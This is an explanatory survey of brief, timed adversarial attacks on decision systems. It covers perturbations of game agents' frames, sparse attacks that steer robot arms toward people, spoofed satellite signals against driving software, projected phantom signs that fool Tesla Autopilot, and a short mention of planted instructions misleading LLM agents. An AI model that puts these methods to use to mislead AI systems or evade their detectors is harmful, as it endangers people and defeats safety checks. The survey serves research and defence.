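# Brief, well-timed manipulation of AI and other automated decision systems

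## What a brief, well-timed manipulation is

A brief, well-timed manipulation is an attack that gives an automated system false information for a short time, timed so that the system acts on it before anyone can correct it. Researchers have studied such attacks on game-playing programs, driver assistance, industrial controllers and AI agents that operate software on a person's behalf. Stock markets face a related problem at the moments when they set a price. Some of these systems are AI, and others follow simple, fixed rules.

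Parcel sorting is a simple example. A belt carries each parcel towards a gate for five seconds, a camera reads the label ten times a second, and the machine picks a chute from the last three readings before the gate. If somebody holds a false label in front of the camera for 0.3 seconds while the parcel is still more than a second away from the gate, it has no effect, because later readings replace the false ones. If they hold it there during the last 0.3 seconds before the gate instead, the parcel goes down the wrong chute and onto the wrong lorry.

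### The basic terms

The sorting machine is a *decision system*, meaning a program that turns observations into actions without a person approving each one. The term covers both a neural network that steers a car and a few lines of code that switch on a fan. The *critical window* is the period when a false input changes the outcome much more than at other times. Here it is the last 0.3 seconds before the gate. The *attack budget* is the number of time steps, or the length of time, in which the attacker may interfere. If the camera takes fifty readings of each parcel and the attacker may falsify three, the budget is 6 per cent.

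A *transient attack* falsifies the system's input only briefly. A *persistent attack* needs lasting access or lasting falsification to work. For example, someone who alters the depot's address database has to keep it altered until the lorries leave. Both terms refer to how long the attacker interferes, so a transient attack can still do permanent damage.

It does so by coinciding with the *commitment point*, the moment after which nobody can practically withdraw a decision. For the parcel, this is the drop into the chute. In other systems the point is harder to find. *Voice Agents* (2026), on assistants that act on speech, places a "commitment boundary" where an interpretation stops being provisional because the system has stored it, built a plan on it or turned it into a request ready for execution. This need not be when the speaker stops talking.

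Saligrama (2026), in *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?*, defines commitment more strictly for control systems, as the first action that leaves no safe way to continue if some still-plausible alternative turns out to be true. The observation produced by that action comes too late to justify it. A system cannot always wait until it knows more. In one example, a controller runs a device that may be healthy or worn, and any command that would reveal the wear also uses up the device's heat margin. Over T rounds, the controller needs evidence of order 2 log T, which grows with T, but the evidence it can collect safely has a fixed ceiling. Saligrama's controller faces uncertainty and no attacker, but an attacker would benefit from the same ceiling because the system cannot always gather enough further readings to outweigh a false one.

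A commitment point can also be measured. In *Dynamics-Induced Commitment in Learning-Based Robotic Penalty Kicks*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated a humanoid kicker against a four-legged goalkeeper. They restarted kicks from stored moments, ordered the kicker to aim at one side or the other, and recorded where the ball went. They counted a side as open while the kicker could still reach it at least half the time. Both sides stayed open until about 0.29 seconds before contact, but the kicker's final side could already be predicted with about 92 per cent accuracy 0.5 seconds before contact. A goalkeeper that moves on the early prediction therefore commits while the kicker can still switch sides.

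Against scripted feints, a goalkeeper that acted on its early reading saved 50.2 per cent of shots, while one that waited saved 73.6 per cent. Waiting helped much less against a kicker that reacted to the goalkeeper. It raised the accuracy of the reading from 36.7 to 73.2 per cent but the save rate only from 24.0 to 24.6 per cent, presumably because a late reading leaves too little time to get across the goal. A better predictor raised the save rate to 47.2 per cent.

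The critical window may come before the last visible step. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes tests that forced AI agents to name an action at successive points in their written reasoning. At the median, the preferred action stopped changing 49 per cent of the way through. In 753 decisions the text also announced a choice, and in nearly all of them the preference had settled before the announcement, by a median of 523 tokens (words or pieces of words). A settled preference is weaker than a commitment point, because the agent has not yet done anything irreversible. Still, *ToolHazard* (2026) offers evidence that early moments can matter most. Instructions planted in the material that agents read misled them more often when the agents met them at the earliest possible step. One plausible reason is that an agent carries what it reads early into every later step.

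### Comparing the times

Whether a transient attack works depends on how long the false input lasts, how long the system takes to commit to an action after observing the input, and how long it takes to detect and correct the error. *Detection time* runs from the start of the attack until a person or system detects it. The attack succeeds if the false input lasts long enough for the system to accept it, the system commits before anyone corrects the error, and nobody can easily undo the action.

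Some invented numbers for the depot illustrate the comparison. The false label covers the last three readings, which take 0.3 seconds. The gate then takes 0.4 seconds to swing and drop the parcel, so commitment comes 0.7 seconds after the false label appears. A scale under the belt compares the parcel's weight with the weight on file for that label and raises an alarm 0.6 seconds after the label appears. Stopping the gate takes another 0.5 seconds, or 1.1 seconds in all, so the attack succeeds even though the alarm sounds before the parcel drops. The depot then changes only the gate, fitting a slower one that takes 1.0 second.

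| Time from the first appearance of the false label | Fast gate | Slow gate |
|---|---|---|
| False label disappears | 0.3 s | 0.3 s |
| Alarm sounds | 0.6 s | 0.6 s |
| Correction takes effect | 1.1 s | 1.1 s |
| Parcel would drop | 0.7 s | 1.3 s |
| Result | Wrong chute | Gate stops in time |

The depot could also have left the gate alone and put a tray under it, so that a worker could pick out wrong parcels. That would have moved the commitment point to when the lorry leaves, perhaps hours later.

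Security engineers have long compared times in this way. *When to Invest in Security?* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) traces the idea to the security writer Winn Schwartau, who introduced it informally in 1999. Schwartau counts a system as secure when P > D + R, where P is the protection time, which an attacker needs to carry out the attack, D is the detection time, and R is the reaction time, which the defender needs to restore a safe state. A jeweller's plate-glass window gives no protection time, so if the alarm takes one second and the police take two minutes, the shop is exposed for 121 seconds. Schwartau's computer network, with ten seconds for detection and nine minutes for reaction, is exposed for nine minutes and ten seconds.

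Car engineers apply the same inequality to accidental faults. The safety standard ISO 26262 requires that detecting a fault and reaching a safe state take less time than the fault would take to cause a hazardous event, according to *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024).

The jeweller's burglar takes more with every minute, so police who arrive in one minute instead of two save part of the stock. In a transient attack with a single commitment point, the loss comes all at once. Cutting the total correction time at the depot with the fast gate from 1.1 to 0.8 seconds would not prevent the loss, because the parcel drops at 0.7 seconds.

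### Where a critical window comes from

Some windows exist because of a rule. A stock exchange that sets the day's final price in an auction at a published time tells everyone when orders will count most. A rule can also make a defender slower to react at predictable times. Farhang and Grossklags give the example of Ethiopian Airlines flight ET-702, which its co-pilot hijacked on 17 February 2014 and landed in Geneva at 6:02 a.m. The co-pilot had announced the hijacking to ground control, so it was detected quickly, but the Swiss Air Force sent no escort because it did not operate before 8 a.m. on weekdays. The case involves no decision system, and nothing in the account suggests that the co-pilot chose the hour for this reason, but anyone who knew the timetable could have planned around it.

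Other windows depend on the state of the world. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Hong and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with the video game Pong, where a small change to the picture makes an AI player lose the point when the ball is close to its paddle but does no harm when the ball is far away. Such moments don't follow a fixed schedule, so an attacker has to watch the scene or predict it.

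A window may also come from the system's own state, which outsiders may be unable to see. Self-driving cars usually combine satellite positioning with laser scans and motion sensors. A common method, the Kalman filter, predicts the car's position and then corrects the prediction by a fraction of the gap between it and the measurement. That fraction grows when the filter's estimate is less certain. In *Drift with Devil*, Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) tested false satellite signals on recorded sensor data, using the filter from Baidu's Apollo driving software. Even with the strongest attacks they could construct, 71 per cent of attempts shifted the estimated position by less than 50 centimetres, too little to take a car off the road. But when the filter's estimate was uncertain, the error could grow exponentially until the filter rejected correct readings from the other sensors as outliers.

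An attacker cannot choose when such periods occur, so Shen and colleagues' method probes for one and then exploits it. With up to two minutes available and well-chosen settings, it pushed the estimate off the road in at least 97 per cent of attempts on every recording, and success took less than 35 seconds on average. Even if the vulnerable period is brief, an attacker who cannot predict it has to be present for longer, and two minutes of false signals is long for a transient attack.

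A system may also pause between checking its own state and acting on the result. The resulting flaw, which software engineers call *time of check to time of use*, occurs when a program checks something that then changes, and acts on the outdated result. It is listed as *CWE-367* in MITRE's public catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses. The definition, as reproduced on the University of Bamberg's *CWE-367* page, requires that the change invalidate the result of the check. The information was true when the program checked it, so a more accurate check would not help. It helps to shorten the pause, prevent changes during it or check again at the moment of use.

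### Tolerance to an attack with a start and an end

Lanotte, Merro and colleagues (2019), in *A Formal Approach to Physics-Based Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems (Extended Version)*, define attacks partly by their timing. They divide time into numbered slots. A class of attacks is a function that assigns to each malicious activity, such as forging a particular sensor's signal, the set of slots in which the attack may carry it out. These slots all lie between a start m and an end n, and n may be infinite, so the definition also covers persistent attacks.

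Let Sys stand for the system and Sys ∥ A for the system running alongside attack A. The system *tolerates* A if

Sys ∥ A ⊑ Sys,

which means that every observable course of events under attack could also have occurred without it. Observable events include messages, violations of safety conditions and a complete halt of the physical process. The system is *vulnerable* to A if observable behaviour departs from the normal range during some interval m′ to n′. This interval cannot begin before the attack does, but it may begin well after the attack has ended. Lanotte and colleagues call a short attack with a long delay a "quick nasty attack", because the delay gives the attacker time for camouflage. They also call attacks temporary or permanent, by which they mean the duration of the effect: a single false command that wrecks an engine is permanent in their vocabulary and transient in the one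 used here.

The worked example is an engine cooled by a controller that follows a simple threshold rule and is not AI. The engine starts at 0 degrees and warms by 0.6 to 1.4 degrees per slot. When the sensor reads above 10 degrees, the controller sends one command to start cooling. The attack acts only in slot m, blocking the command if the controller sends it then. For m from 1 to 8, the system tolerates the attack because the engine cannot yet be warm enough to trigger the command. From slot 9 onwards, a blocked command can make the engine unsafe four slots later. The alarm comes one slot after that, which is fast but still too late, because the controller never repeats the command and the engine heats up until it fails.

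A manipulation must also last a minimum time to do harm. In another attack on the same engine, the false input lowers the temperature reading by 4 degrees from the first slot onwards. Eight slots of false readings do no harm, but nine can make the engine unsafe in slots 14 and 15, after the false readings have stopped, without setting off an alarm.

An attacker who knows the right moment to act can succeed with a shorter attack. *A Formal Approach to Cyber-Physical Attacks* (Lanotte, Merro and colleagues, 2016), an earlier version of the work, reports simulations in which blocking the command in one arbitrary slot succeeds about 10 per cent of the time, since the cooling starts about once every ten slots. Blocking ten slots in a row almost always succeeds, but an attacker who knows the timing needs to block only one.

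The definitions also let an engineer test a whole class of attacks at once. Lanotte and colleagues construct the most powerful attack in a class, which may attempt every permitted activity in every permitted slot, and prove that a system that tolerates it tolerates every attack in the class. A system that fails this test may still withstand all the realistic attacks. The guarantee holds only for the mathematical model of the system, and while a cooling loop can be modeled in a few lines, a large neural network cannot.

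### Neighbouring kinds of attack

Timing side-channel attacks also depend on time, but the attacker learns a secret, such as an encryption key, by measuring how long a computation takes, and need not feed the system anything false. Training-data poisoning does use false data, but the attacker inserts it before the system goes into use. Poisoning changes the *policy*, the rule an agent uses to choose an action from what it observes, whereas a transient attack briefly gives an unchanged policy misleading input.

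Backdoor attacks are the most similar to transient attacks. An attacker alters a model in advance so that a particular trigger, perhaps a small mark in an image, later produces a chosen action. The trigger may appear for only an instant, but it works because of the earlier change to the model. A transient attack does not require changing the model first, so an inspection that finds the model unaltered does not rule one out.

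## Game-playing and robot agents misled at a few time steps

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. At each time step the agent observes its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a reward, a number such as the points it has just scored. Over many episodes, training adjusts the agent's policy for choosing actions to increase the total reward. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network, which may work directly from the image on a game's screen. Many agents also learn a value function, which estimates how much more reward will follow from the current state.

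A calculated change to an image's pixels, often too small for a person to notice, can change the output of a neural network that reads the image. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) showed that such changes also mislead agents playing four Atari 2600 games. The attack altered every frame, so the attacker needed uninterrupted control of what the agent saw. Other researchers soon asked whether altering a few frames would be enough.

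### Choosing the steps

Lin and colleagues posed this as an optimisation problem. An episode has L steps. At each step t the attacker sets a switch bₜ to 1 (attack) or 0 (leave alone) and chooses a perturbation δₜ, so that the agent sees sₜ + bₜδₜ instead of the true observation sₜ. The attacker tries to make the agent's expected total reward as small as possible, subject to

Σ bₜ ≤ Γ,

where the sum runs over the whole episode and Γ is the attack budget, far smaller than L.

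An attacker cannot feasibly try every schedule. Each step is either attacked or not, so an episode of L steps has 2^L possible schedules, a number with 121 digits when L is 400. Even with exactly ten attacks in 400 steps, there are about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ schedules. The attacker would also have to run the game separately for each schedule instead of scoring them all against a single recording, because a changed action changes every later observation.

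Lin and colleagues therefore used a shortcut, which they call the relative action preference function:

c(s) = max π(s, a) − min π(s, a).

Here π(s, a) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s, so c is the difference in probability between the agent's most and least preferred actions. The attacker attacks whenever c reaches a threshold β.

Two invented states in Pong, where the actions are up, stay and down, illustrate the method. In the first, the ball is far away and the policy gives the actions probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33. The gap is 0.01, so the agent's choice hardly matters. In the second, the ball is about to pass above the paddle and the probabilities are 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01, a gap of 0.96. With β at 0.5, the attacker perturbs only the second state, making the agent choose "down". In the experiments, such a perturbation changed no pixel by more than about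 0.7 per cent of the brightness range.

Some agents estimate the value of each action instead of giving it a probability. For these agents, Lin and colleagues first converted the estimates into probabilities with the softmax function.

The threshold sets the budget only indirectly. A lower β means more attacks, but the attacker cannot know in advance how many states will pass it, or whether a better moment will come after the budget has run out. (Mathematicians study such choices between acting now and waiting as optimal stopping problems.)

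The experiments tested agents trained with two widely used algorithms, DQN and A3C, on Pong, Ms. Pac-Man, Seaquest, Q*bert and Chopper Command. On average, attacking 25 per cent of the time steps reduced the agents' reward as much as attacking every step. The DQN agents were more vulnerable than the A3C agents in most of the games, but not in Pong.

A quarter of an episode is still a lot of interference. A game contains many critical windows, one for each approach of the ball, and the attacker has to interfere in most of them to spoil the whole score. The result shows that timing cuts the number of time steps an attacker must disturb to a quarter, but not that one brief intervention is enough.

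Lin and colleagues also tried to steer the agent to a particular state, which they call the enchanting attack. A video prediction model forecasts the frames that would follow from different sequences of actions. A planner samples 2,000 sequences, keeps the 400 that end closest to the target and repeats the search around them. The attacker then perturbs one frame to make the agent take the first planned action, observes the result and plans again. For targets up to 40 steps ahead, this succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time in three of the five games. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the forecasts were less accurate. Unlike the timed attack, it alters every frame on the way to the target. The targets were states that random play had reached, and they were not especially dangerous for the agent.

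*Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (Kos and Song, 2017) gave clear early evidence that timing matters. Kos and Song altered a Pong agent's input frames only when its value function exceeded a threshold, which happens when the agent is close to scoring. This attack altered about 120 frames per episode and was very effective. Altering every tenth frame regardless of the state changed about 125 frames and did little damage. Since the number of altered frames was almost the same, the difference must come from the timing. The comparison covers only one game.

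In another test, Kos and Song calculated a perturbation on every tenth frame and reused it for the frames in between. This worked as well as calculating a new perturbation for each frame. An attacker can therefore avoid most of the computation, but still needs access to every frame to alter it.

Value and preference measure different things. A high value means a lot of reward is near, whether or not the next action will affect it. A strong preference means the policy sharply favours one action at this step, which doesn't imply that much depends on the choice.

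### Predicting the damage

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the *critical point attack*, which replaces both signals with a forecast of an attack's consequences.

1. Beforehand, the attacker collects observations from the agent's environment and trains a prediction model. Given a state and an action, the model outputs the next state.
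2. At each step of the real episode, the attacker uses the model and the agent's policy to forecast the state s that the agent would reach M steps later without interference.
3. The attacker repeats the forecast for every possible sequence of N forced actions, letting the agent react normally for the remaining steps. Each sequence leads to some state s′.
4. The attacker compares the two outcomes with a damage measure, D = |T(s′) − T(s)|, where T is a number that expresses how much danger the agent is in. If D exceeds a threshold for some sequence, the attacker carries it out. Otherwise the attacker waits one step and starts again.

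The attacker has to define T for each task. In the driving game TORCS, Sun and colleagues used the car's distance from the middle of the road. They set N to 1 and M to 3, so a single false observation had to put the car in a dangerous position three steps later, and the attacker compared 200 steering angles at every step. Suppose the middle of the road is 0 and the edge is 1. If the car would normally be at 0.10 after three steps, and one wrong turn of the wheel would put it at 0.95, then D is 0.85. The attack did the most damage with a threshold of about 0.82, so the attacker would strike in this case.

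Attacking one step usually made the car crash or lose control. Lin and colleagues' method needed about 80 steps, or 20 per cent of a 400-step episode, to cause the same loss of reward. The critical point attack needed two steps in both Pong and Breakout, while the older method needed six in Pong and five in Breakout.

The driving comparison somewhat favors the new method. The preference function works only for agents with a short list of possible actions, so Sun and colleagues tested it on a separate driver, trained with a different algorithm to choose among a few fixed steering positions. Part of the gap between 1 and 80 may come from the difference between the drivers. The Atari figures, which differ by a factor of about three, are probably a better guide to how much the forecast helps. Those figures count the false frames needed for a single failure. Two false frames make the paddle miss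 one ball, and the attacker would have to repeat them to make the agent lose the game.

Sun and colleagues' main objection to the preference function is that an agent can strongly prefer one action even when taking another would cause little long-run loss. On a straight stretch of road, their driving agent strongly preferred to go straight because it was earning a lot of reward there, so the preference function selected those steps. But a car that swerves for one step on a straight road has room to recover at the next. The damage measure favoured steps near a corner, where the car was less stable and the same error sent it off the road.

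The forecast identified the critical moments in TORCS with only 81.5 per cent accuracy, and it does not account for anything after step M. Because the formula uses an absolute value, D is also large when a forced action would bring a straying car back to the middle of the road.

Sun and colleagues trained a second agent, the *antagonist*, for attackers who cannot write down a measure of danger. At each step it outputs a probability of attacking and the wrong action to induce, and it attacks if the probability exceeds 0.5 and it has not reached its limit on attacks. Its reward is the negative of the victim's, so it learns by trial and error when attacks reduce the victim's reward most. It needed to attack at three steps in Pong and Breakout, one more than the critical point attack, and at between one and five steps in four simulated robot tasks. Each step in the robot tasks lasts about 4 milliseconds,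 so the false input lasted no more than 20 milliseconds in total. The antagonists for these tasks had first trained on 8 million frames.

Waiting for the right moment does not always help an attacker. Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting Self-Triggered Control*, trained an attacker that blocks control signals without falsifying them, so the machine keeps repeating the last command it received. Against a standard controller for a pendulum and for a pole balanced on a cart, the attacker learned to start blocking at the first step of every episode and continue without a pause. With a simulated drone, it typically waited one step. The average blocking time needed to bring down each of the three systems was between 0.8 and 1.1 seconds. Timing gives an attacker an advantage only when a system is more vulnerable at some moments than at others, and these systems are presumably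 about equally vulnerable throughout because they fall over when nobody corrects them.

### Recent attacks on games and robot arms

These early experiments used small networks and simple games. Work from 2025 and 2026 has improved the perturbations and moved on to robots, but much of it no longer limits the attack to a few time steps.

He, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, perturb every step. They object that older methods calculate each perturbation separately, so successive errors may conflict. Their attack uses a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, to generate each perturbation from the recent states, actions and perturbations. It reads this history over several windows at once, by default three, covering 5, 10 and 20 steps.

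A second component estimates each perturbation's *advantage*, A = Q − V. Q is the return the attacker can expect after applying the perturbation in a given state, and V is the expected return from that state in general. These estimates can be far too high in situations the training data do not cover, so He and colleagues use A / (1 + λ|A|) instead. This barely changes small estimates but keeps large ones below 1/λ. With λ = 1, an advantage of 0.1 becomes 0.09, and an advantage of 9 becomes 0.9.

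In Breakout, four agents that scored between 356 and 427 points without interference scored between 6 and 8 under this attack and between 44 and 58 under Lin and colleagues' timed attack. In a football simulation, simpler attacks tended to make the player lose the ball, whereas this one tended to make the player pass to the opposing team, roughly as one would expect from errors that build on each other. These results are little guide to how well the method would work if it could interfere at only a few time steps.

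Robot arms give a more direct test of sparse attacks. Huang, Wang and colleagues (*ANNIE*, 2025) attacked two models, ACT and Baku, that turn camera images and a task into arm movements. They counted an attack as successful only if the robot broke a safety limit, not if it merely failed at the task. The limits were based on ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work beside people. Depending on the task, a violation meant that a dangerous tool came too close to a person, an object moved too fast or was released too early, or the arm hit something it should have avoided.

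A frame of a robot video has no "wrong answer" for the attacker to aim at, and a target chosen at the start goes out of date as the arm moves. Huang and colleagues therefore trained a *leader* network, which takes the current images and the desired kind of violation and outputs the direction and size of the deviation in the next movement. The attacker then calculates the change to the image that produces this movement. When the attacker altered every frame, the attack succeeded in 10 to 100 per cent of runs, depending on the task. The average over nine tasks was 66 per cent for Baku and 50 per cent for ACT.

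In one scenario with Baku, Huang and colleagues found that attacks succeeded every time when they altered every frame, but less often when they altered every second or every third frame. An adaptive schedule also succeeded every time, while altering one frame in 3.05 on average. It attacked often while the leader's suggested deviation was large and skipped frames once the deviation became small. Researchers also use fixed intervals to test agents that plan with a learned model of the world, as in *ARB4WM* (2026).

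The adaptive schedule altered almost the same share of frames as the schedule that used every third frame, so its better result comes from choosing which frames to alter. This result comes from a single scenario, though. The useful frames came early in the movement, when a deviation sets the direction of everything that follows, whereas in Pong they came at the last moment. Altering a third of all frames is also, again, a lot.

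Huang and colleagues tested the attack that alters every frame using a real robot arm, which held a knife and was told to cut an apple. In 4 out of 10 trials, the arm pointed towards a nearby person and approached. They had applied the attack to recorded sequences and replayed these on the robot, so the trials show that the resulting movements are physically possible and dangerous, but not that an attacker misled the robot live.

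In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested in simulation whether a robot recovers when an attack stops after a second or two. They placed a patch covering about 5 per cent of the image in the camera views of OpenVLA-OFT, a robot policy. They then removed the patch at a chosen moment and let the same policy continue with clean images. The robot worked in chunks of eight steps, each lasting 0.4 seconds. They counted time from the patch's first measurable effect on the robot's actions.

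| Patch removed | Runs that still succeeded, long tasks | Runs that still succeeded, shorter goal tasks |
|---|---|---|
| At the first measurable effect | 77.9% | 96.8% |
| After 0.4 seconds | 70.7% | 93.5% |
| After 0.8 seconds | 64.9% | 75.0% |
| After 2 seconds | 36.2% | 39.3% |

Without a patch, all the runs in this comparison succeeded. To test whether any disturbance of that length would do the same harm, Wu and colleagues tried three controls on the long tasks. After two seconds of a random patch, 95.7 per cent of runs still succeeded. With random action errors as large as those from the attack, 89.9 per cent succeeded, and with errors of that size always pushing in one direction, 87.0 per cent did. Something about the path along which the attack leads the robot makes recovery harder, but the experiments do not identify what.

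Every failed run ended because the robot ran out of its allotted steps. No object left the workspace, and nothing irreversible happened in the usual sense. The commitment point was the step limit, and the attack used up the time before it. Some of the runs might have succeeded with a higher limit.

The patch was also in view for longer than the two seconds suggest. On the long tasks, its first measurable effect typically came about three seconds into the episode. Wu and colleagues did not choose a particularly damaging moment, so a well-timed patch might do more harm in less time.

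### What the attacker needs

In all the attacks that falsify observations, the attacker must control what the agent sees at the chosen moment. Most also require a copy of the agent's policy, which the attacker uses to calculate which change to the input produces which action.

| Attack | Steps falsified | What the attacker needs besides control of the input |
|---|---|---|
| Value threshold | About 120 per Pong episode | The policy network and its value function |
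| Preference threshold | 25% on average | The policy network |
| Critical point attack | 1 in TORCS, 2 in Pong and Breakout | The policy network, a prediction model and a damage measure for the task |
| Learned antagonist | 1 to 5 | The policy network and long practice against it |
| Adaptive attack on a robot arm | About one frame in three | The robot's model and a leader network trained for the task |
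| Advantage-based attack | Every step | The policy network, or a substitute for it |

The attacks that target the fewest time steps need the most preparation. Sun and colleagues trained their prediction models on about 20 million frames, and for the Atari games the models forecast the console's memory contents instead of the picture. They also assumed that a suitable perturbation can produce any action the attacker chooses. This assumption matters more for them than for an attacker who targets a hundred steps, because an attacker who targets only one cannot try again if the perturbation fails.

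Attacks vary in how much effectiveness they lose when the attacker has no copy of the policy. Attackers usually train a substitute, calculate perturbations against it and hope the perturbations also work on the real target. With ACT, Huang and colleagues' success rate fell from 0.5 to 0.1, no better than they achieved with full access to the model and a randomly chosen direction for the deviation.

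In Breakout, by contrast, He and colleagues found that substitutes worked well. Agents that normally scored 356 points or more scored 20 to 28 under the advantage-based attack and about 70 under Lin and colleagues' timed attack. The timed attack did more damage than a simple attack on every frame, which left the agents with 118 to 130 points. But the attacker could practise in the same game as often as necessary, which few people can do with somebody else's robot.

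*Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) studies an attacker who sees only the first few frames of a robot's task and has to design the patch from those. This limit is realistic, and it makes timed attacks especially difficult because they depend on following the scene.

Controlling the input is the harder requirement. In the game experiments, researchers altered the frames inside the program. For robots, Huang and colleagues point to tampering with the cameras, the robot's memory or the network link over which many robots send their images to a remote server. Any of these would be a serious break-in, and an attacker who managed one could often keep the access. A brief attack may therefore still depend on persistent access beforehand.

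An attack also cannot run in real time if it takes longer to calculate than the gap between two observations, as *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2021) points out. This limit matters for moving machines but not for game simulators, which pause while the attacker calculates. One solution, from the same paper, is to calculate in advance a single perturbation that works in any state. Faster generation also helps. The method of He and colleagues took 1.56 milliseconds per perturbation in Pong, compared with 13.4 for Lin and colleagues' method.

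Avoiding detection may be a weaker reason for attacking rarely than it looks. Lin and colleagues argued that an attacker who perturbs every frame is more likely to be caught. But an attack by He and colleagues alters every step, and they report that it effectively evaded the two detectors they ran on its perturbed states. Limiting an attack to a few steps matters more where the attacker's access to the input is rare or brief.

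### Measured defences

Kos and Song continued training their Pong agent while adding random noise or adversarial perturbations to its frames. The agent then withstood perturbations of the same type, including some larger than those used in training. The researchers thought it might still be vulnerable to stronger attack methods, though at the time these were often too slow to use against a running agent.

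Nine years later, He and colleagues tested that concern on Pong agents with three kinds of protection: training against attacks, training that penalises a policy for changing its output when the input changes slightly, and a method based on game theory. Pong scores run from −21 to 21, and the protected agents scored between about 18 and 21 without an attack. They still scored 14 to 20 under Lin and colleagues' timed attack, but the advantage-based attack reduced their scores to between −12 and −1, which meant they lost. Blurring the frames or reconstructing them to remove the perturbation helped more than training against attacks, but the attack still did considerable damage.

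The defences stopped the older type of perturbation whenever it was used, but they didn't solve the timing problem. A simple attack on every frame did about as badly against the protected agents as the timed one, with scores of 16 to 20. Knowing the best time to attack doesn't help if the attacker can no longer change the action. The stronger perturbations do change the action, and someone could presumably combine them with a method for choosing the moment.

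*Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a way to train teams of agents to withstand well-timed attacks. A planner looks 20 steps ahead and tends to start attacks where it predicts the team will lose the most value.

Detection is the main alternative to robust training. *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight* (Lin, 2017) proposed a defence that predicts the current frame from earlier ones and compares the policy's response to the predicted frame with its response to the frame it received. A large difference indicates an attack, and the agent can then act on the predicted frame instead. In five Atari games, this defence detected attacks and preserved reward better than the baseline methods. In principle it should suit brief attacks especially well, because the frames just before them are clean, whereas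 a long attack gradually corrupts the frames used for prediction.

A detector is convincing only if it works against an attacker who knows about it. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) reports such a test for a robot defence. When the attacker put little weight on avoiding detection, the attack worked but the defence detected it. As the attacker put more weight on avoiding detection, the attack became harder to detect but weaker, until it had no more effect than a patch of random noise.

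Even a reliable detector has to be quick. Wu and colleagues trained a recovery module that helps the robot act correctly while the patch is still in view, and switched it on after different delays. They tested it on states from which the robot could still have succeeded with clean images. On the long tasks, 7.7 per cent of runs succeeded without the module, 47.4 per cent when it started 0.4 seconds after the first measurable effect, and 20.5 per cent when it started after two seconds. On the shorter tasks, the figures were 21.4, 88.1 and 39.3 per cent. Two other modules, trained on different adversarial data, did about as well at each delay, so the extra 1.6 seconds made far more difference than the choice of module.

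## Driver assistance misled by a sign shown for half a second

In the experiments on games and robot arms, researchers changed images inside the program or replayed altered recordings. A road car is easier to reach, because anyone on a public street can put something in front of its camera. In 2019 and 2020, a group at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev, in Israel, used projectors and a television screen to mislead two driver-assistance systems then on sale. Some of the images lasted less than half a second. The results apply to the hardware and software of those years, and later cars may behave differently.

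Engineers grade driver assistance systems by how much of the driving they do. A Level 0 system only warns the driver, while a Level 2 system steers and brakes under the driver's supervision. The Mobileye 630 PRO, a camera behind the windscreen with a small display, is Level 0. The group also tested Tesla's Autopilot, which is Level 2, in a Model X with two generations of Autopilot computer, HW 2.5 and HW 3. Systems of this kind use AI to find signs and pedestrians. Their object detectors are neural networks trained on labelled pictures.

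### Projected signs and figures

Nassi, Ben-Netanel and colleagues (2019) began with the Mobileye device. In *MobilBye*, they projected speed-limit signs onto a white screen and drove a Renault Captur towards it at about 25 km/h. The device accepted signs in the wrong colours and signs with unusual limits, displaying 71 as 70, 88 as 80 and 180 as 110, but it rejected all seven wrong shapes they tried. It recognised signs shown for 100 milliseconds but missed shorter exposures, probably because of the camera's frame rate.

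In a test on a real street, the researchers mounted the projector on a drone. The speed limit was 30 km/h, but the driver-assistance device displayed 90. The device cannot accelerate a car, so any harm would have depended on the driver believing the displayed limit.

Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020), in *Phantom of the ADAS*, extended the work to the Tesla. They define a phantom as an image without depth that makes an advanced driver-assistance system (ADAS) react as if to a real object. On a closed road, they projected an image of a pedestrian onto the tarmac and drove a Tesla with HW 2.5 towards it at 18 miles per hour (29 km/h). The car braked by itself to 14 miles per hour (23 km/h). In another test, projected lane markings led the car across the yellow line into the oncoming lane, according to the group's project page, reproduced in Paganini (2020), *Phantom of the ADAS*.

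The Tesla also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, which measure distance and should have detected nothing where the pedestrian seemed to stand. The researchers think the car probably followed a "better safe than sorry" policy, braking for an obstacle in the camera image even when no other sensor confirmed it.

### How long the image has to last

To find the shortest reliable exposure, the researchers put a screen two metres in front of the Tesla and projected a stop sign onto it at 24 frames per second, so each frame lasted about 42 milliseconds. They made 24 videos. In the first, the sign appeared for one frame in every second; in the second, it appeared for two frames, and so on up to a full second. Within each video, the sign started one frame later each time, so the result did not depend on a particular starting moment. The Tesla recognised every sign that lasted longer than 416 milliseconds,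 or ten frames.

That figure comes from few trials. In each video, the sign appeared once from every possible starting frame, which gives 15 showings of a ten-frame sign and only one of a full-second sign. The figure is also the exposure at which the attack became reliable, so an attacker who can repeat the image could presumably show it for less time.

*Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, a WIRED article that the university's Cyber@BGU group republished, reports that an eighth of a second was enough to fool the Mobileye device. That is three frames at 24 frames per second, and it may simply be the shortest display time above the earlier figure of 100 milliseconds that a projector running at that rate could produce.

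In the best-known experiment, described in *Demo*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues added a stop sign to the upper left corner of nine consecutive frames of a McDonald's advertisement from YouTube, for 500 milliseconds in all. They had also written an algorithm to find where in a video viewers are least likely to notice such an addition. They played the advertisement on a 42-inch television in the middle of a campus road because they did not want to break into a real digital billboard. The Tesla, now with HW 3, approached with Autopilot on, detected the sign and stopped in the road.

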